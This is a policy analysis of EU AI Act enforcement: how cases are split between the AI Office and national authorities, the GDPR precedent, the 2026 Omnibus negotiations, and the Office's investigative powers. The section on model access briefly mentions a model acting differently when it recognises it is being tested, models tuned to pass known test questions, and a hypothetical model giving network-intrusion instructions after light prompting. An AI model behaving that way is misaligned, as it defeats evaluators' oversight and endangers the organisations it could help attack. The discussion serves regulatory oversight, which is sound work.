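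Pooling experts doesn't guarantee having enough of them. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to be able to check such claims, for instance about computing use and test results. A central office that cannot do this has little advantage over a national one. And if there is only one team, nobody else can notice its mistakes.

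### The record of data protection law

The main evidence for uneven enforcement comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. A company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. Under this "one-stop shop", the lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority doesn't accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a vote that binds the lead authority.

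Google, Meta, TikTok and many other technology companies have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the largest cases. By January 2025 it had imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, and about €3.5 billion of the €5.9 billion total across Europe, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual survey. It was slow to reach these decisions. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved, a figure the Irish authority disputed.

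Three of the best-known cases went to the Board:

| Case | Time to final decision | Irish draft | Result after the Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's information for users | 2 years 9 months | A fine of €30–50 million | A fine of €225 million (2021) |
| Personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram | 4 years 7 months from the complaints | Meta could in principle rely on its contract with users | Meta could not; fines of €390 million in total (announced in January 2023) |
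| Facebook's data transfers to the US | 2 years 9 months | An order to suspend transfers, without a fine | The order and a fine of €1.2 billion (2023) |

The Board settled nine disputes of this kind by the end of 2023, and eight were about draft decisions by the Irish authority. The Irish authority took the Board to court for ordering it to investigate Meta further, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025.

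The evidence is mixed for the common conclusion that Ireland protects the companies it hosts. Ireland has fined companies more than all the other countries put together, but in the largest cases it did so only after a vote by the other countries' regulators. The complaint about delay is better founded, since Meta continued the practice at issue for more than four years while the advertising case ran.

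The GDPR comparison is more useful for general-purpose AI models than for AI systems. Christoph argues that central enforcement for these models avoids the fragmentation that slowed the GDPR. The GDPR's bottleneck comes from giving each company's cases to its home country, and a similar rule for models would probably have recreated the bottleneck in Ireland. The AI Act's ordinary procedure for AI systems has no such rule, so any national authority can act against a dangerous system on its own market. The bigger risk there is that authorities wait for each other or reach different conclusions.

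Central enforcement is not necessarily quick either. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023, a few months after the relevant duties began to apply, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025. That took two years, only slightly faster than Ireland's case against WhatsApp.

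### Can common procedures fix a decentralised system?

For data protection, the EU kept the one-stop shop and improved the procedure. A regulation adopted in November 2025, which applies from April 2027, sets common rules for handling cross-border complaints and for hearing companies and complainants. The lead authority must share its view of the key issues with the other authorities early. It should normally finish an investigation within 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases.

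Sharing the issues early could make a difference. Under the old procedure, other authorities often learned what the lead authority thought only when it sent them a finished draft, after years of work on its position. The deadlines are less promising. Ireland took about two years to draft its WhatsApp decision, so it would have met the 27-month limit for a complex case. A deadline also doesn't give an authority more investigators. noyb, the Austrian campaign group behind the complaints about Facebook and Instagram, argued that the new rules would make procedures more cumbersome. Whether it is right won't be clear until some large cases have gone through the new system.

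National authorities can work together when the task suits it. According to the Austrian chamber of commerce's *AIG Newsletter 30 March 2026* (WKO, 2026), 25 data protection authorities are checking during 2026 whether organisations properly tell people how they use their data, and will combine the results in one report. This kind of coordination could work well for hiring tools or credit scoring, where authorities have many similar companies to check. It would help less with a frontier model, because there is only one company to investigate and few authorities have staff who can test the model.

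Common procedures can therefore address much of the complaint about uneven enforcement. They do not relieve the shortage of evaluators, and the case for a central body would be considerably weaker without that shortage.

### Are the national authorities ready?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities under the AI Act and to name a single point of contact for the public and other countries. In June 2025, Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, reminded them of this in a letter, the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). He also asked them to report each authority's money and staff and to assess whether these were adequate.

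Marcelin reported in the briefing published by the European Parliament's research service that, by March 2026, the Commission's list of contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. This widely repeated figure was not a good measure of readiness. An April copy of the list, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marks three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision. It also omits Denmark, Finland and Hungary, which had already appointed authorities under national law.

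The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, keeps a more detailed tracker. On 17 June 2026 it counted nine countries that had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Another 12 had only a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

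Germany's law entered into force on 29 July and made the federal network regulator the market surveillance authority, contact point and place for complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). With Germany, at least ten countries had a contact point in national law by the end of July. The Commission's list also included Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, but their arrangements were still incomplete in June. Depending on whether those three are counted, roughly ten to thirteen of the 27 member states had a contact point a year after the deadline.

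Even these numbers are less reliable than they seem. Denmark is one of the nine countries in the June count, and Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) lists it as one of only four states, out of 21 surveyed, with a national AI law in force. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark still had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. Both accounts could be right if the Danish law of 2025 doesn't cover the transparency duties that had just begun to apply.

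*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 72 bodies with responsibilities under the Act in the 27 member states and three neighbouring countries. In two-thirds of these countries, several existing regulators share the work. The count is looser than the June tracker's, as it includes authorities in Austria and Belgium that had not been formally appointed by then, but national arrangements do vary. Cyprus gave everything to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland named 15 bodies. In *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that national officials see a risk of inconsistency and want stronger coordination at EU level, but expect no quick solution. Schrepel (2026) argues in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* that national enforcement now tests the EU's single market more than national rules do.

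Delays on this scale are normal in the EU, so they are little evidence of a problem specific to AI. When the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing, required countries to appoint an authority, the Commission sent formal warnings to 18 of them, Agence Europe reported. Most high-risk rules have also been postponed, which gives governments more time. But the first prohibitions already apply, and nobody can properly enforce them against AI systems in a country without an authority.

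Slow appointments are a reason for the Commission to use its power to take governments to court, and perhaps for an EU body to take over neglected cases in the meantime. They are a weaker reason to move serious cases to Brussels permanently, because most countries will have authorities eventually. It is harder to say whether those authorities will be any good. According to the European Commission's *Article 70* summary, the Act requires governments to give them ample resources and staff who understand AI, but an appointment doesn't show that a government has done so.

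### Subsidiarity and local knowledge

Under the EU treaties, the EU should act only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve a goal themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. This principle, called subsidiarity, applies wherever the EU and its members share responsibility, as they do for the single market. If some countries do a poor job, that does not justify EU action unless the EU would do better.

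Frontier models meet the subsidiarity test for central handling fairly easily, because their reach is wide and evaluators are scarce. A hiring tool that one small firm sells in one country does not, even if it causes serious harm there. Subsidiarity therefore supports dividing cases by whether national action can work, rather than by severity alone.

National authorities have local knowledge that a central AI office would have to acquire for 27 countries, in 24 official languages. A financial regulator already knows how banks decide on loans, and a medicines agency knows how hospitals use software. Euronews (2025) reported Ireland's choice of some 15 authorities as a sign that the country was ready to enforce the Act, although a single authority would be simpler for companies. Even frontier models need some local scrutiny, because safeguards that work in English may fail in Maltese or Estonian,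 and a national authority is more likely to notice.

People harmed by AI are also closer to a national authority. They can complain in their own language to an office that knows their country's courts and employers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office has its own online complaints tool for cases under its responsibility, so distance needn't prevent anyone from raising a problem. Challenging the outcome is harder, because challenges to Commission decisions go to the EU courts in Luxembourg, where people other than the company concerned usually struggle to show that a decision affects them directly and individually enough to bring a case.

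### When the only authority fails

If one of 27 national authorities is slow, another may act. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so Italy did not have to wait for a lead authority. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Some people thought the order heavy-handed, but it led OpenAI to add information for users, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training before it restored the service.

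A central authority with exclusive powers has no such substitute. If it is slow, understaffed or wrong about a model, the whole EU is unprotected. It could also suffer regulatory capture, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it supervises. Even without bribery, an office that depends on a few companies for information, and hires from the same small group of experts, can gradually come to see risks as the companies do. Lobbyists would also have only one office to persuade, although a large central office is better able to resist them than a small national one with two AI specialists.

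Politicians have already complained about slowness. 高 writes that after the Hugging Face incident, Benifei criticised the EU for learning about it from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Both spoke within about two months of the Office gaining its enforcement powers, so their complaints are early evidence of impatience more than of failure by the Office.

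One safeguard would be to let national authorities act temporarily when the central body misses a deadline to respond. The 2022 draft did the reverse by letting the Commission step in when national authorities did nothing. A temporary national power would reduce consistency somewhat, and companies would dislike it, but it would preserve the main advantage of having 27 authorities. It would be most useful for urgent restrictions, because an authority can sometimes see that a product is causing harm even if it can't test the model behind it.

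### Why the central body need not be the Commission

The argument for centralisation is convincing for frontier models and for a few products with the same reach. Handling these cases centrally requires a body that can pool scarce experts and make decisions for the whole EU. An independent agency could do that. The association DIGITAL SME wanted one staffed by experts from the member states, which could make binding decisions on technical standards and would train national authorities. It compared this agency to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A board of national regulators could also fill the role if it had its own laboratory and could bind its members by vote, as the European Data Protection Board does in disputes.

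Supporters of central handling need separate arguments for choosing the Commission, because the scarcity of evaluators and the spread of risks across borders have no bearing on which central body should do the work. The Spanish presidency pointed to the efficient use of resources. Supporters might add that an existing department can start work sooner, or that the treaties make it easier to give the Commission strong powers. They would also have to show that the Commission can enforce the law impartially while it promotes European AI and negotiates with the governments of the companies it supervises.

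## How cases are divided between the AI Office and national authorities

EU legislators chose the Commission as the central body but did not give it every serious case. Since August 2026, which authority handles a case has depended mainly on whether the case concerns a model or a system and, for most systems, on who made the underlying model. The main rules are in Articles 75 and 88 of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, rewrote much of Article 75 and left Article 88 unchanged.

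### The dividing line

Four questions, taken in order, identify the authority responsible for a company that provides a model or system:

1. Does the case concern the duties that come with providing a general-purpose model, such as documenting it or reducing systemic risk? The Commission alone enforces these duties, through the AI Office.
2. If the case concerns an AI system, is that system a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, or part of one? If so, the AI Office alone is in charge.
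3. If not, did one company, or companies in the same corporate group, develop both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on? If not, a national authority is in charge.
4. If so, does one of the exceptions in Article 75(1) apply? If one does, the case stays with a national authority. Otherwise it belongs to the AI Office.

Deployers usually answer to a national authority. The AI Office supervises them only if they also provide the system or belong to the provider's group. If a supermarket chain uses a hiring tool from a model developer, the developer answers to the AI Office and the supermarket to its national authority. The EU's own institutions answer to the European Data Protection Supervisor instead.

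The second question reintroduces the 45-million-user threshold that the 2022 draft shared with the Digital Services Act. The AI Office now supervises any AI system inside a service that the Commission has designated as very large, even if the system doesn't run on a general-purpose model. This includes a simple program that ranks posts on Reddit, if it counts as AI.

The third question has odder results. A ten-person start-up that trains its own language model and builds a tutoring app on it falls under the AI Office. A large software company that sells hiring tools across the EU using a model licensed from another company falls under national authorities. If the model's developer then buys the software company, supervision of the tool's provider moves to the AI Office, even though the tool and its risks haven't changed.

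There is still a good reason for the rule. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the model, in the instructions the company added, or in the filters around both. If one company made all of these, a single authority can examine them together, whereas two authorities would have to divide the investigation before either knew where the fault was. The rule works best for products that are little more than a model with a user interface, and less well for specialised tools, where most of the difficulty comes from the field in which they are used.

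The 2024 version of the Act already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also made the model, as Osborne Clarke's comparison of the two texts shows. That version did not make those powers exclusive or mention corporate groups or online platforms. The Omnibus replaced it six days before it was due to apply, so nobody tested shared supervision in practice.

### The exceptions

Article 75(1) leaves some systems with national authorities even if one corporate group made both the system and the model:

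- AI related to products that have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts;
- safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
- high-risk systems used in the administration of justice, for example to help judges interpret the law.

The national authority responsible for a case depends on where the AI system is used. For high-risk AI in a regulated product, it is normally the authority that already checks the product. For a bank's high-risk systems, it is normally the financial supervisor. For systems used in policing, migration and the courts, it is the data protection authority or a body with similar independence.

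The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions is narrow because it covers only the systems they provide themselves, and few police forces train general-purpose models. If a model developer sells a finished tool to the police, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the police.

The exception is also poorly worded. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) covers only financial services. Taken literally, the condition would leave police and border authorities with almost no exemption. Legislators probably meant the condition to apply only to financial institutions, since the rules on police systems are in Article 74(8), but a company or a government could dispute this reading.

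The exception for justice covers only the courts, although the category of high-risk uses it comes from also includes systems meant to influence elections. The AI Office would therefore handle a case about a model developer's own tool for influencing voters.

None of these exceptions applies to systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine.

### Links between the two levels

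The Act gives national authorities several ways to involve the AI Office, and obliges the Office to keep them informed:

| Situation | What the AI Office does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A national authority suspects a breach in the Office's area and sends a reasoned request | Says whether it will act or explains why not | 4 months |
| A national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model | Obtains the information and passes on what it considers relevant | 30 days |
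| The Office plans to restrict, withdraw or recall a system | Notifies the authority for each market concerned before deciding | "Without undue delay" |
| A provider reports a serious incident involving a high-risk system in the Office's area | Informs the authority in the provider's country | "Promptly" |
| A category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in two or more countries | Coordinates any joint investigation | None |

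The four-month deadline covers only the Office's decision on whether to act. The national authority sends its request through its country's single point of contact, naming the company, the facts and the rules it thinks the company has broken. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request. If it opens a case, it must report major developments and the outcome. If it refuses, or takes the full four months, Article 75 gives the national authority no temporary power over the provider. The authority can still act against deployers outside the provider's group. This helps when the problem is a particular use of the product, but much less when the problem is the product itself.

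A national authority that suspects a hiring tool of discriminating may need to know how the developer trained the underlying model, which the tool's maker may not know. The authority must first make "all appropriate efforts" to get this information itself. After that, the AI Office can enforce access. The authority still depends on the Office to judge what is relevant, which could be a problem if the two understand the case differently.

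National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's provider where this is necessary and proportionate for their own work. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. National authorities must in turn assist the AI Office with inspections and other measures in their territory. When an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the Office must have the relevant national authority's assistance.

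Notice of a planned restriction gives a national authority time to object informally or to prepare hospitals, schools or companies that rely on the product, but not a veto. The Office must also consult authorities "where appropriate", which leaves it a good deal of discretion.

Incident reports may not reach the country where the incident happened, which needs them most. The provider of a high-risk system ordinarily reports to the authority in that country. For systems under the AI Office, the provider reports to the Office, which forwards the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system from a company with an Irish representative contributes to a death in Portugal, Article 75 expressly requires the Office to tell the Irish authority, but not the Portuguese one. The Office would presumably tell Portugal anyway, but the rule should require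 it.

Three of the five links in the table are for high-risk systems. Until the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the four-month request and the notice of restrictions are likely to matter most.

### Disputes over national measures

When a case belongs to a national authority, the Commission's main power is to settle disputes over what that authority does. Articles 79 to 81 keep the procedure from the 2021 draft, in which a national ban extends to the whole EU if nobody objects or the Commission upholds it. The adopted version is faster, normally giving a company that breaks the rules at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall its system before the authority provisionally restricts or bans it.

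The other countries and the Commission still have three months to object, but only 30 days if the Act prohibits the practice. After an objection, the Commission must decide within six months instead of nine, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice.

The periods for objecting and for deciding both start with the original notification. If a country notifies a ban on 1 March, another authority can object until 1 June, and the Commission must still decide by 1 September. The Commission may therefore have only three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice, to assess a system it has never tested.

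If a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the national authority can order the company to remove the risk. The Commission then reviews the order, with no fixed deadline. Where a product's own safety law already has an equivalent procedure, authorities use that procedure instead of the Act's.

The procedure can spread one country's good decision across the EU or stop a bad one, but it begins only after a national authority has taken a measure. If a dangerous hiring tool is on sale in 20 countries and no authority acts, the Commission has nothing to review and can only propose a joint investigation.

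There is no equivalent procedure for measures by the AI Office. National authorities can comment when the Office notifies or consults them, but they cannot force a formal review. The company concerned can go to the Court of Justice.

### How governments and Parliament negotiated the line

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. Its explanatory memorandum listed "centralising oversight" of a large number of AI systems among the measures. The Commission estimated that supervising these systems and running an EU-level sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new AI, would take 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. It expected centralisation to save member states some money.

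The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That is hard to accept for this part of the proposal, because moving supervision from national authorities to the Commission is a policy choice, and governments soon suggested several alternatives.

On 12 February 2026, the Council of the European Union circulated a second compromise text from its presidency. The text would give the AI Office exclusive charge of systems and models from the same corporate group, and of AI in very large platforms and search engines. The only exceptions were regulated products and critical infrastructure. The text already required the Office to notify national authorities before restricting a system, but did not yet include the four-month reply. It also set out the Office's enforcement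 powers in the law itself, whereas the Commission had wanted to define them later in an implementing act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects replies from twenty-one governments. Spain did not object to the basic division, and Germany supported central supervision of AI in the largest platforms and of most systems from providers of models with systemic risk. The objections were about how much further the Office's role would extend.

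Germany mainly objected that responsibility would depend "arbitrarily" on who developed the model rather than on the risk of the system. It wanted to protect established supervisors, particularly in finance. Poland feared that if a few companies came to dominate the market for models, most AI supervision would in practice move to the EU. The Netherlands expected the same result, but because smaller organisations would find it easier to develop their own models. Both could be right, because the rule applies to any company that makes both the model and the system, whatever its size.

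Poland also worried that a company could avoid the Office by putting its model and its product into separate legal entities. The reference to a single "undertaking" addresses this, but Czechia and Italy complained that the term was unclear, and Italy suggested that "group" might be better. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies, and the AI Office will probably read the term the same way. The final Article 75 doesn't define the term, so joint ventures and large minority shareholdings may cause disputes.

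Other governments were concerned about the AI Office supervising state bodies. The Netherlands imagined AI Office inspectors arriving at the premises of a court or a police force. Austria argued that only an independent national authority could supervise such bodies, and that the AI Office was not independent of politics. This objection is stronger than the general appeal to national competence, because supervisors can see sensitive data and internal procedures. It applies to the Commission in particular, and would be weaker against an independent EU agency.

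The final law meets some of the governments' requests:

| Request in February 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|
| Exempt the financial sector (Germany) | Yes, for certain systems that financial institutions provide |
| Exempt police, migration and court systems (Austria, Netherlands) | Partly |
| Exempt systems for public benefits (Netherlands) | No |
| Leave prohibited practices to national authorities (Austria) | No |
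| Limit the Office to cross-border cases (Estonia) | No |
| Let the Office act on platforms only if the company's home country has not (Ireland) | No |
| Let national authorities raise concerns on their own initiative (Slovakia) | Yes, with a reply within four months |
| Let national authorities refuse burdensome requests for help (Sweden) | No such right in Article 75 |
| Add safeguards where the Commission certifies systems it also supervises (Spain) | Partly: independent certification bodies must do the assessments |

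The Dutch request about benefits is striking given the childcare scandal. Under the final law, if a model developer sells a government a tool for detecting benefit fraud, the AI Office supervises the developer, and a national authority supervises the benefits agency as the deployer. This split is reasonable if the tool is faulty, but the Dutch scandal was largely about how the tax authority treated people, which a national authority would still have to deal with.

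The Netherlands also identified the most serious weakness in the plan, which is that national authorities could not step in if the AI Office decided not to pursue a case. The Office's duty to answer within four months makes a refusal visible and obliges the Office to explain it, but does not allow national authorities to take the case themselves. Estonia's and Ireland's proposals would have kept a larger role for national authorities, but would have led to arguments over which cases were cross-border or whether a home authority had done enough.

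After the provisional deal of 7 May 2026, Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The final text includes the additional exceptions for public authorities, finance and justice. Its rule on deployers is narrower than the Netherlands had feared, because it leaves most of them under national supervision.

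### Three ordinary cases

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that runs on a model the company built, and the chatbot has too few users to fall under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules. The Commission enforces the company's duties for the model. The AI Office also supervises the chatbot, because the same company made both and no exception applies. If the chatbot fails to tell people that they are talking to a machine, the Office can act, because that duty already applies.

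The answer changes if a school uses the chatbot to mark exams, which is a high-risk use. Austria pointed out in its comments that an organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system by giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The school does not belong to the developer's group, so a national authority would supervise it once the high-risk rules apply. If that authority thinks the chatbot itself breaks the rules, Article 75(2) requires it to cooperate with the AI Office on an evaluation and to inform the AI Board and the other authorities.

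For example, a start-up might license a model from a large developer and build software that helps doctors read scans. The Commission enforces the model developer's duties, but the AI Office does not have exclusive charge of the tool, because the start-up and the developer are separate companies. If the tool counts as a medical device, the national authority for medical devices normally supervises it, and the high-risk rules apply from August 2028. The same would be true if the model developer had built the tool itself, because regulated products are an exception to the AI Office's exclusive charge.

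If the tool misses tumours, the authority may need to know whether the start-up adapted the model badly or the model was unsuitable from the beginning. If it can't get this information from the companies, it can use the 30-day route. The start-up can also complain to the AI Office if it thinks the developer has broken its duties, for example by withholding documentation. The patient's case therefore stays in one country, while the AI Office investigates the model in Brussels.

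A bank's use of AI to score individuals' credit is high-risk. Many credit scorers are statistical programs that do not run on a general-purpose model, and the national financial supervisor is normally responsible for them. The supervisor is also normally responsible if the bank builds its scorer on another company's general-purpose model. If the bank developed the model itself, the AI Office would be responsible under the third question, but the exception for financial institutions leaves the case with the financial supervisor.

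Ireland had asked in February who would supervise a credit scorer whose provider had also developed the model it runs on. The final law is clear on this only when the provider is a financial institution. If a technology company sells banks a scorer that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises the technology company and the financial supervisor supervises the bank. A customer wrongly refused a loan could have a case involving both, although the bank would be the obvious place to start.

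### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It designated Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large platforms the same day, as The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the total number of designated services at 28.

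ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA. OpenAI reported 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports that the Commission classed it as a search engine because it responds to users' questions, including by searching the web. OpenAI has four months to meet the additional duties, or until the end of December according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

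The AI Office was already in charge of ChatGPT before the designation, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. But the exceptions that keep some cases with national authorities no longer apply to any part of the designated service. If OpenAI added a feature that counted as a medical device, a literal reading of Article 75 would make the AI Office responsible for it under the AI Act, while the national authority would still apply medical device law. The Office would also supervise AI from other companies that OpenAI integrated into the service.

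The designation names ChatGPT as a whole, but Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* describes the user figure as one for ChatGPT search. If the designation covered only the search function, the AI Office would still supervise the rest of the chatbot, subject to the exceptions. The difference is greater under the Digital Services Act, where the designation's scope could determine which conversations OpenAI has to include in its risk assessments. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

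OpenAI now has separate duties for its models, for ChatGPT as an AI system, and for ChatGPT as a search engine. The Commission has a central role in all three, but the procedures differ. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act also use "systemic risk" differently. In the AI Act, the risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas in the Digital Services Act it includes the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or children, however capable the technology is.

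Suppose ChatGPT repeatedly gave teenagers advice that encouraged self-harm. The recitals of the Omnibus make the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry". The Commission officials who enforce that law would start with OpenAI's risk assessment, its safeguards and an independent audit, and could ask the AI Office for its opinion. The AI Office could still investigate a breach of the AI Act. The authorities would have to coordinate and take each other's fines into account to avoid punishing OpenAI twice for the same conduct.

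This order makes sense because it should save OpenAI from preparing two assessments of the same problem. Under the same recital, officials may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which is harder to defend. If OpenAI refused, the AI Office would have to request the documents again under its own powers, even if colleagues elsewhere in the Commission already had them.

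## What the AI Office can demand, order and fine

The AI Office's powers over a company depend on whether the Office is investigating a model or a system. Its powers over models are in Articles 89 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act. Its powers over systems are mainly in Articles 75a to 75d, which the European Union's AI Omnibus added in 2026. The Office can examine a model more deeply than a system, but it can search a company's premises or charge the company for each day of delay only when it is investigating a system.

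The Act gives some of these powers to "the AI Office" and others to "the Commission". This makes no legal difference, because Article 3(47), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. A company challenging a decision therefore has to sue the Commission.

### From a complaint to a request for information

Suppose an American developer with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion offers a model that the Act classes as having systemic risk. A German software firm that builds on the model complains that the developer has not supplied proper documentation. The firm also says that, with a little prompting, the model gives working instructions for breaking into company networks.

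Article 89 gives "downstream providers", the firms that build systems on somebody else's model, this right to complain. The complaint must include the facts, the rules the developer has allegedly broken and the reasons for thinking so. The Act sets no deadline for a reply. Besides its public complaints tool, the Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, as 高 reports. The Office can also act on its own initiative, for instance by checking whether a developer keeps to a code of practice it has signed.

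The Office would probably start informally. The law firm WSGR reports in an August 2026 alert that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. The Act itself provides for a "structured dialogue", which the Office may hold before the Commission requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. The developer cannot insist on this dialogue, so a developer that stalls in informal talks may receive a formal request without further warning.

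If the developer put the model on the market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Office could do little about the complaint before then.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance, without consulting the AI Board. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for misleading answers. Article 78 limits the Commission to strictly necessary data and requires it to protect trade secrets and delete data it no longer needs. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

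In August 2026, the Office titled its first formal requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not answer falsely. Article 91 of the AI Act does not distinguish between requests a company may decline and requests it must answer, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. A developer should therefore assume that it has to answer unless the Commission tells it otherwise.

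### Access to the model

If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board, whose opinion does not bind it. The Office can use an evaluation to check whether the developer complies with the Act only if it has already requested information and found it insufficient. This condition does not apply when it investigates a systemic risk at EU level. The Office could therefore test the model's hacking abilities without requesting information first, but in the dispute about documentation it would have to start by requesting the documents.

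Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends a model questions and receives its answers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, is much more specific. The Commission can also demand access to:

- the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds;
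- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the state of the system while evaluators interact with it, which they may inspect and modify;
- anything that the developer's own employees can use.

A test's result can depend on what access the evaluators have. Through an ordinary API, they get the same refusals as any customer, so a failed attempt to get hacking instructions may only show that the safeguards held that day. With internal access, they could test a version without safeguards and see what an attacker would gain by bypassing them. Access to the system's state could help them find out whether the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

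The Commission must set out in a decision what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the work. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, because the developer could otherwise see the test questions and adjust the model to pass them.

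The Commission can have independent experts carry out the evaluation. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, and it finds others through an open call or public procurement. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with one, looking back at least 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban would be simpler, but it would exclude several of the few organisations that can test frontier models, because they have worked for the developers. The developer can challenge an expert's independence, and the Commission decides.

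In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute welcomed a draft of these rules because they provided legal certainty. The rules also create a security problem, because anyone who copies the weights has the model, and each additional person with access makes theft a little easier. The experts must maintain security protocols, but the simplest protection is to run the tests on the developer's own computers.

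### Mitigation, commitments and withdrawal

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from the developer. The word is misleading, because a developer that refuses risks a fine. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission can require it to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
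- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

This list leaves out Article 55, which contains the main safety duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore needs an evaluation that has raised serious concern before it can order the developer to strengthen its safeguards against hacking. Article 93 sets no such condition for taking the model off the market, although a court would still ask whether such a drastic step was proportionate if nobody had tested the model. In practice, the Commission could probably obtain better safeguards by raising the possibility of a restriction.

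The Office must inform the AI Board of any such measure, but this requirement appears in the article on the scientific panel's alerts, so it may apply only to cases that begin with an alert. The Office must notify national authorities before it restricts a system, but Article 93 does not require the Commission to notify them before it withdraws a model. If anything, notice is more important for a model, because a hospital may depend on several products that run on it.

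In September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's models, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, withdrawal and recall are much the same, since the developer can switch the model off for European customers. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and no order to the developer can bring those copies back.

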